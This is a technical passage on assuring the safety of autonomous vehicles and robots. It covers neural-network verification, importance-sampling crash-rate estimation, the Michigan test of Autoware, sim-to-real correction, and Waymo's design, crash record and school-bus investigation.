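Another set of problems concerned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate identifies a set of states that satisfies the safety limits and that the system never leaves. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. Results on larger machines are harder to find, and no problem in these two sets has close to the 36 variables of a walking robot.

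The tools can give conflicting results on borderline cases. In 50 problems about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. So for at least one problem, α,β-CROWN reported a proof and another tool reported a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither. Ladner and colleagues explain that computers round numbers, so a network's output can fall on either side of a limit depending on the software that runs it. Under their rules, a counterexample can miss the limit by up to 0.0001 and still be accepted, and the conflicting proof is not treated as wrong. An engineer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the vehicle needs.

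Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck gave none, although its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. This would help safety assessors, who can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network but have to take an answer of "proved" on trust if it comes without a checkable proof.

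### What one proof covers

The cruise-control proof from ARCH-COMP is among the easiest. A car with a neural controller starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The car in front then brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof shows that at each of 50 steps, 0.1 s apart, the gap is at least 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s.

The proof doesn't cover an emergency stop at 8 m/s² by the car in front, because the model sets that car's braking in advance. It also doesn't cover a following car that starts 60 m behind, or anything after the first five seconds. An engineer can widen each of these assumptions and run the tool again, but the computed sets then grow and the proof may fail.

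The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact positions and speeds. A tool can allow for errors in the state estimate if their size has a known limit. In the earlier example, suppose the controller sees x + e instead of x, where e is at most 0.2 in either direction. The next state is then 0.5x − 0.5e, so if x starts between 1 and 2, it moves to between 0.4 and 1.1 instead of between 0.5 and 1. In the long run, the proof guarantees only that x ends up within about 0.2 of zero. If a sensor fails and e reaches 1, the guarantee no longer holds. MonoRace's accelerometer failed in a similar but more complicated way.

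Verification is much harder when the car uses a camera, because nobody can write down the set of all images it might see. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that avoids this problem by using a second neural network to generate the camera image. That network's inputs are the distance to the obstacle and four numbers that represent other variation in the scene. CLIPPER can then verify the image generator and the controller together. The car has only two state variables, distance and speed, and its equations are linear.

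Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor refute safety in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly by calculating how far the car could roll without braking, which doesn't involve the network. The other 2,752 remain open. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce while each of the four numbers stays within 0.01 of zero. A real camera with a dirty lens or facing the sun may produce quite different images.

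## Estimating real-world failure rates from simulation and staged tests

Current formal proofs cover a few seconds of simple driving, such as one car following another. For city traffic, testers run the car many times, in simulation or on a closed track, and count how often it fails. This works well when failures are common, but a planner good enough for public roads fails so rarely that an ordinary test may produce no failures.

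### The cost of waiting for a crash

Suppose a car crashes in one simulated run in a million, so p = 0.000001. A tester who makes n independent runs and divides the number of crashes by n gets an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np)

Estimating a crash probability p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, so the number of runs n must satisfy np = 100. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. With only 100,000 runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and the estimate is then zero.

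The 10% here is one standard error, so the estimate will miss by more than that about a third of the time. *Safe Start* (2026), a study of decisions under extreme risk, uses Chebyshev's inequality, a more cautious rule that limits the chance of missing by more than a fraction ε of p to about 1/(ε²pn). Under this rule, 2 billion runs are enough to guarantee a 95% chance that the estimate is within 10% of the true rate.

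### Making danger more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the natural probability of a situation x and c(x) the probability that the car crashes in it. The tester draws situations from another distribution, q(x), that contains more danger. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash rate unchanged:

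p = Σ P(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, with each crash weighted by w(x) = P(x)/q(x). To estimate this average, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that end in a crash and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these encounters and in no others, so its crash rate is again one in a million encounters. If the tester makes half the runs dangerous cut-ins, each cut-in run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs the car crashes about 100 times, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 0.000001. The relative error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

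### When the weights mislead

The estimate is right on average only if q gives some probability to every situation that can cause a crash. Even then, the estimate from a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose the car also hits any debris that falls from a lorry ahead, and that debris falls in one encounter in a million. The true crash rate is now two in a million. If the tester's q includes falling debris only once in 10 million runs, each run with debris has a weight of 10.

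A test of 20,000 runs will contain no debris 99.8% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.2% of tests, a single debris crash adds 10/20,000 to the estimate and makes it about 250 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is correct, but a single test will almost certainly give a figure that is too low, and the 100 crashes from cut-ins will make that figure look precise.

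*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that a poor q can produce more random error than plain sampling. An ideal q would eliminate random error, but it would draw only situations that end in a crash, so the tester would have to know them all beforehand. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples.

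Weights are less stable for long drives, because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios P/q for all the actions the tester has altered. If each of 100 actions has a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the average weight is 1, but a typical weight is 0.75⁵⁰, which is less than one millionth, so a few drives with very large weights determine the result.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by altering very few actions. The simulated traffic behaves naturally except at selected moments, when a vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used RL to train the traffic to do this. Ordinary RL learned nothing useful because almost all driving is uneventful, so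 the researchers trained only on the critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, one method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate as precisely as 190 million tests in natural traffic. Its weighted crash rates also agreed with those from 234 million ordinary runs. One variant of the training produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate, so a test that causes more crashes is not necessarily more accurate.

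### Fourteen driving skills

In October 2026, a team led from the University of Michigan published a two-part test that an outside assessor can use without access to a car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam, with set tasks that a car passes or fails. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) sets out the method, and *Part II* reports the results.

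The team mainly tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision under set conditions. It drove in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, during the day in clear or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

For the competency test, the team chose 14 skills that cover the main ways vehicles collide with each other and with pedestrians. These types of collision made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. The team used recordings of human driving to set the difficulty of each test. The roundabout tests used rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts, and the others used the Argoverse 2 dataset, which supplied 11,701 examples of one car cutting in front of another.

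A cut-in is defined by how far ahead the other car is when it starts to move across and how much slower it is travelling. If it is 4 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, the tested car must brake at 5²/(2 × 4) ≈ 3.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The team rated cut-ins as low risk if they required braking of 0.27 to 1.96 m/s², medium risk up to 4.41 and high risk up to 7.06, which is about the limit on a dry road. It left out easier and impossible cases, and tested the riskier regions more densely.

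This produced 783 cases across the 14 skills. Autoware drove each case three times and failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed six skills, including responding to cut-ins, following another car and stopping at traffic lights, and failed the other eight.

| Failed skill | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 153 | 71.2% |
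| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 297 | 55.6% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 222 | 45.9% |
| Turning right into traffic | 111 | 32.4% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 120 | 6.7% |
| Vehicle turning right into the car's path | 216 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% |

The team deliberately chose hard cases and did not reweight the results, so these percentages are not crash rates on the road. The passes are also less conclusive than they look. The cut-in test had 36 cases, and a car that fails 2.6% of cases would have a 39% chance of passing all of them if the cases were independent.

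Autoware passed some tests by narrow margins. It never collided when a vehicle in the next lane drifted towards it, but Liu and colleagues classed its behaviour as aggressive in 51% of those runs. It could also be too cautious, usually waiting several seconds to drive on after a pedestrian had cleared a crosswalk.

Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a pass, but this figure depends on the strong assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. They set the chance of a hidden failure nearby to zero. In their own driving test, however, Autoware got stuck at one roundabout only when another car encroached from a particular relative position, so testing only nearby cases would have missed the fault.

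### Thousands of laps in simulated traffic

To estimate a crash rate, the team needed simulated drivers who crash about as often as real ones. Each simulated driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team scaled the probability of each type of human error i by a factor I_i, so that crashes of type k occur with a frequency of roughly

R̂_k = Σ A_{k,i} I_i

where A_{k,i} is the contribution of error i to that type of crash. An optimiser picked factors between 0.5 and 2 to bring these frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. The team then ran the simulation again and repeated the adjustment.

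The resulting simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This close match is only partly independent evidence of realism, because the team had tuned the drivers to crash statistics. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people. People may behave differently around an autonomous vehicle, according to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that a planner can benefit from unrealistic people in a simulator.

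The test makes this traffic more dangerous with the 2021 method. At each moment, it gives every possible manoeuvre u by a nearby vehicle a score

V(u) = P(u) × P(crash | u)

Suppose a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in sharply and a one in 100 chance of changing lanes gently. The sharp cut-in would cause a crash 10% of the time, and the gentle lane change one time in 10,000. Multiplying the two probabilities for each manoeuvre gives scores of 0.00001 and 0.000001, so the test is ten times as likely to choose the sharp cut-in. The test changes the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total score.

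The crash probabilities in these scores come from a model of human driving, because the assessor knows nothing about the tested car's software. If the car has a weakness that human drivers don't, the test may rarely produce the manoeuvre that exposes it. To limit this problem, the method mixes natural behaviour with the dangerous manoeuvres, but a failure that occurs only in the natural part can still have a large weight in the estimate.

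Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 330 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so a planner this unreliable hardly needs importance sampling. The method would save far more effort on a planner that crashed at the human rate, which would take 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes, but the team did not run this test on such a planner.

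The crash rate covers only Autoware's planning. The team bypassed its perception software and gave the planner the true positions of other road users, so a car that relied on its own sensors could crash more often. On the other hand, the simulation counted contacts at speed differences below 5 mph, some of which would probably never appear in official crash records. Neither problem is likely to account for a factor of 1,000.

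The laps also exposed faults that engineers can correct. When Autoware had the right of way, it often failed to yield to an aggressive driver. In another case, it stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

### On the test track

The team also tested two real cars at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) faced a car turning left across its path and a child stepping into the road. Both were dummies on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla used its own sensors and avoided a collision in all ten tests, five of each kind. This result is compatible with a true success rate of only 72%. The tests also cover just two of the 14 skills.

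Autoware drove a real Lincoln around a physical track while a computer sent it the positions of simulated vehicles. This tests real steering and braking without risking a real crash. The Lincoln had several kinds of virtual collision, as in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues give no crash rate for it.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

A search for failures can find them even when plain sampling finds none, but its results need careful interpretation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the lorry while the simulator adds errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

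They then trained an RL policy to choose errors that cause a collision, with a preference for likely ones. After 1,000 training runs, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. Another method repeatedly retrained a generative model on the 30% of runs in which the vehicles came closest. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but with errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the lorry would have needed to brake harder than it physically could.

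None of these percentages is a crash rate for the lorry, because the errors were selected by a search and the team did not reweight the results. Warner and colleagues also assumed the size of the errors instead of measuring it. In the direction of travel, the standard deviation is 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m at 50 m. They argue that a lorry with sensors better than assumed should be at least as safe, but this does not cover a sensor that always errs in the same direction, because the assumed errors average zero.

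### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Importance sampling corrects for choosing dangerous situations too often. It does not correct a simulator that predicts crashes poorly, as MonoRace's did.

A few real trials can reveal the size of the error. The tester runs the policy in n real situations and in simulated copies of the same situations, then makes N further simulated runs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combine them as

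estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is the simulated result and Y the real one. The first sum is the average over the further simulated runs, and the other is the average difference within the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 paired trials, it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation but 80% in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 92 + (80 − 90) = 82%.

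How much the corrected estimate improves on the real trials alone depends on whether the same trials fail in simulation and in reality. The robot failed four of the 40 simulated trials and eight of the 40 real ones. If the four trials that failed in simulation also failed in reality, a rough 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from 73 to 91%, compared with 68 to 92% for the real trials alone. If those four all succeeded in reality, the corrected interval widens to between 65 and 99%, and the tester would have done better to ignore the simulator.

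With plenty of simulated runs, the correction helps when the differences Y − f vary less than the real results Y do. In terms of the standard deviations σ and the correlation ρ between real and simulated results, this requires

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

If both sets of results vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Matching average success rates are not enough.

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a Franka Panda, a fixed robot arm that picked up objects and put them down. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and up to 2,100 simulated ones. The arm ran two policies, one that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that the researchers had trained further on seven objects. Each trial earned a score from 0 to 1, and each estimate used 60 pairs.

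| Policy | Correlation | Real score | Simulated score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | none |

Adding simulated runs helped only up to a point, because the 60 pairs limit how precisely one can estimate the simulator's error. In tests between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues also examined a related method from self-driving research. As the number of simulated runs grew, that method's intervals could contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Badithela and colleagues' own method avoids this by using intervals that are valid for any sample size.

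The last row of the table matters most for safety. The arm almost always succeeded from the three easier positions, so there were few real failures for the simulator to predict. A planner for public roads should fail far less often than the arm did. If 40 real trials contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 7%, no matter how many simulated runs are added. A few dozen paired trials can correct an estimated success rate of around 80%, but they are too few to support a claimed crash rate of one in a million.

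The guarantee also requires the tester to draw the situations independently of one another from the conditions of interest and to choose at random which ones to use for real trials. None of these experiments involved a car, a drone or a walking robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same type of estimator, again for robots that handle objects.

### Bounding the gap between a model and a simulator

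Instead of correcting an average result, an engineer can try to bound the error at each step of the robot's motion. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, look for a function γ that satisfies

|E[f̂_i(x, u, w)] − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u)

for every state x and command u. Here f is the simple model that the engineer uses to design the controller, f̂ is a detailed simulator with random disturbances w, and E is the average over those disturbances. The index i stands for one state variable, such as position. The controller must then work for every error up to γ.

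To find γ, they choose sample states so that every possible state is within ε of at least one of them. From each sample state, they run the simulator 1,000 times for each command and compare the average result with the model's prediction. They then fit a function that bounds all the differences and add two margins. The first is Lε, where L limits how quickly the quantities in the calculation can change between neighbouring states. The second allows for random error in the averages.

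In a simulator, a small wheeled TurtleBot drove past obstacles to a target. An earlier controller, whose error bound ignored randomness, caused 44 collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new controller caused none, so its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The method also worked on a simulated pendulum.

The certificate covers less than these results suggest. It gives at least a 95.95% probability that the robot's average path is safe, but individual runs can stray from that path. If the average path clears a wall by 20 cm, a run that strays 30 cm toward the wall will hit it.

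The proof also requires a value for L and a limit on how much the simulator's results vary. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated both from data, although they multiplied the estimated variance by about ten to be cautious. A sudden loss of grip between two sample states could violate the assumption about L. The resulting bound is also very loose. It allows a position error of about 11 cm in each 0.01 s step, but the TurtleBot can move at most 1 cm in that time.

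Despite the paper's title, γ measures the gap between a model and a simulator, and the study used no real robot. The certificate extends to a real robot only if the simulator is accurate enough, which the method assumes. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real data.

### New conditions and new software

Real trials can reveal a simulator's errors only under the conditions tested. Suppose all 40 paired trials in the earlier example took place on dry ground, and the robot succeeds 82% of the time on dry ground but only 50% of the time on wet ground. If it spends a quarter of its working life on wet ground, its overall success rate is 74%. More simulated runs or more dry trials would narrow the interval around 82%, which is too high. The Michigan crash rate is limited in a similar way, because the test included no rain, darkness or roads with speed limits above 30 mph.

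A change in the software also requires new evidence. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, and the repaired version needs its own test. An assessor can reuse the scenarios and the simulated traffic, so repeating the simulated part takes fairly little work. Reusing old paired trials is harder to justify, because they measure the simulator's error for one policy, and a retrained policy may exploit different errors. The Tesla's ten successes likewise apply only to version 12.5.5. Crash rates over millions of road miles avoid the simulator's errors, but a company that updates its software during those miles still has to show that the older miles are relevant to the new version.

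## Waymo's learned driver, its crash record and the school-bus recall

By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Their crash record over those miles is strong evidence about common injury crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths. It also did not indicate in advance that, in autumn 2025, a software change would make the cars pass school buses that had stopped for children.

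### A large model and its smaller copies

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design built around one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly locates the objects around the car. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes and can prompt the car to take another route in situations such as a vehicle on fire ahead, even if the lane is clear. A world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

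The three parts exchange learned vectors, which let training adjust all three together. No engineer specifies what these vectors mean. The parts also exchange a readable description of objects, their attributes and the road layout, so other software can check a plan, for instance by testing whether a trajectory passes through a pedestrian's position.

The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo adapts it into three teacher models, one that drives, one that simulates traffic and one that evaluates driving. It then distils each teacher by training a smaller student model to reproduce its behaviour. The student in the car may differ from its teacher in rare situations, so tests of the teacher are only indirect evidence about the car.

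The driving model learns partly by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The evaluator, which Waymo calls the Critic, also searches recordings of real trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the driving model on them and tests the new version in simulation.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a driving model without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework". But the driver, simulator and Critic all come from the same foundation model, so they may share its errors. If that model underestimates how often people run red lights, simulated drivers may run them too rarely, and the Critic may not detect that the car is unprepared for it. Real driving is the best protection against these shared errors.

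Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company decides whether to release safety-relevant software updates, enter new areas or introduce new vehicles. Its twelve acceptance criteria cover matters such as performance in the intended location, known risks and monitoring for new ones. A steering committee and a Safety Board judge whether the remaining risk meets targets set in advance. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo does not judge this by any single measurement. Waymo both sets the targets and judges whether it has met them, which is one reason outside assessors ask for a safety case.

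### The layer that checks each trajectory

A separate validation layer in the car checks every trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and uses techniques in it that include RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The safety filters on legged robots have the same purpose, but they use an explicit safe set or a stated search procedure.

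A hard constraint can still depend on a learned judgement. A program can apply the rule "stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing" only after the car has recognised the bus and its lights. Engineers could prove that the program always enforces the rule when given the right input, but they could not prove in the same way that a neural network will recognise every bus.

The layer's value also depends on whether it fails in different situations from the model it checks. Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory in one difficult situation out of 10,000, and the layer misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million difficult situations. But if a tenth of the dangerous trajectories come from a perception error that also misleads the layer, and the layer misses all of those, a dangerous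 trajectory gets through about once in 100,000 difficult situations, or 100 times as often.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its published design the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation". At least some of the information used to check a plan therefore seems to come from the model that proposed it.

Engineers can test a learned checker by feeding it thousands of trajectories they know to be dangerous and counting how many it accepts. They also need to test it with misleading sensor data, which may cause the planner and the checker to fail together. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the checker's miss rate, its false-alarm rate or the command the car follows after the checker rejects a plan. The checker may work well, but its assurance currently depends on tests that outsiders cannot examine.

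### One network or several parts

Tesla and the British company Wayve favour end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports their reasons. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had used separate modules "because it was so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". A driver constantly makes small trade-offs, such as how far to cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. Engineers who try to write rules for these trade-offs will get some wrong, while a network can learn them from examples.

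Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said the company originally pitched a plan to "break down the autonomy problem into a bunch of different components" and engineer them largely by hand. Wayve now trains one network for the whole task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs with more data and computing power to overtake complicated ones, as has often happened in AI.

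Waymo accepts part of this argument. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", so the model learns how to represent each object. But he called a single-network design "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Large vision-language models can respond slowly, misjudge positions and overlook objects. A system is also harder to validate when engineers cannot test its parts separately.

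Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. The article gives no test results to support this, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record.

The designs may differ less than the companies suggest. Waymo also uses end-to-end training, in that it trains its parts together, and Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". For assurance, it matters more whether engineers can inspect and test a stage between the sensors and the steering. Researchers cannot yet settle the dispute by comparing crash rates, because that requires mileage figures, and Waymo's are the only ones from these companies that they have been able to use.

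### Crash rates against human drivers

In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of fault. They reported that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The newest figures, on Waymo's safety data page, cover all 271.3 million miles.

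| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |

The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages and differences. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99% due to chance alone. Even the lower end is a large improvement.

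Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The human benchmark uses police reports of passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using incident reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Incidents with a deployed airbag always counted. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

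The researchers started with 977 incidents from all companies and kept 736 after removing those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. About 22% of these were definitely or possibly serious enough to report. The researchers compared crash rates using only Waymo's driverless cars, which had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

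Allowing for random error in the count of 64 crashes, the reduction is roughly 60 to 76%. The researchers may also have misjudged which crashes were reportable, but they would have to have missed about 139 for Waymo to reach the 203 expected at the human rate.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there.

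### Roads, reports and empty cars

Some of the difference between cities may come from the roads. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and eight in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with a human rate of 6.8. If it has 3.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly above the human average but half that of people driving the same mix of roads.

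Waymo adjusts its benchmarks by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, which probably made Waymo look worse in San Francisco. However, Waymo's adjustment is itself a model, which Waymo chose. Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human figures. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so any freeway miles counted for Waymo would make its cars look safer than they are.

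Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes by assuming that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so underreporting probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those two rows.

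Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a comparison in which Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Those claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than the rates for all human-driven cars. They were still 86% and 90% lower than the rates for newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap.

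A more serious problem for injury figures is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. A separate study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so they accounted for about 42% of the gap between the two rates.

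Putting fewer people in danger is a real benefit, but it does not show that the planner drives better. Airbag deployments depend less on who is inside the car, and they fell by 82%. Pedestrian injuries do not depend on the robotaxi's passengers, and Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93.

The types of crash also suggest better driving. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. Jang reached a similar result without using mileage figures. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12% as often as they were hit. A car that braked abruptly could improve this ratio by causing others to hit it, but the 40% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found counts against that explanation.

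Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The size of the reduction is less certain. The results do not extend to other companies, or to roads and weather that Waymo avoids.

### The limit on what zero deaths can show

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to December 2024. If deaths occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

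e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

For 50 million miles, the limit is 6 deaths per 100 million miles. The US rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million, so those miles were compatible with a death rate five times as high. Lowering the limit to 1.2 takes 250 million miles without a death. Showing that the rate is at most half the national rate takes 500 million.

Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car and died. With two deaths instead of none, the upper limit on the death rate is about 6.3/N, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is almost twice the US rate.

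Waymo's record does not yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, although the reduction in serious injuries makes this plausible. Leaving out the crashes in which other drivers struck the Waymo would lower the limit to 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate. But a fair comparison would also leave out crashes in which someone else hit the human driver, which would lower the national rate. That rate includes rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than city roads.

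Software changes further weaken the evidence about deaths. Jang writes that "each software release is a discontinuous change in the insured risk". Jang's insurance pricing model therefore treats cities and software versions separately. Even with 648 crashes over 116 million miles, the model gave each city's own record only 12 to 46% of the weight and the average across cities the rest.

The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use for about nine weeks. NHTSA estimated at the time that Waymo drove about two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles over that period. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on the death rate would be 17 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the national rate. Injury crashes are common enough to allow a more useful comparison. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have had about 68 over that distance, compared with about 12 at Waymo's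 own average rate. A release that had injury crashes as often as human drivers would therefore be detectable within weeks, but one that doubled the risk of a fatal crash would not.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It paused, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation on 17 October, the car passed near students who were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars drove.

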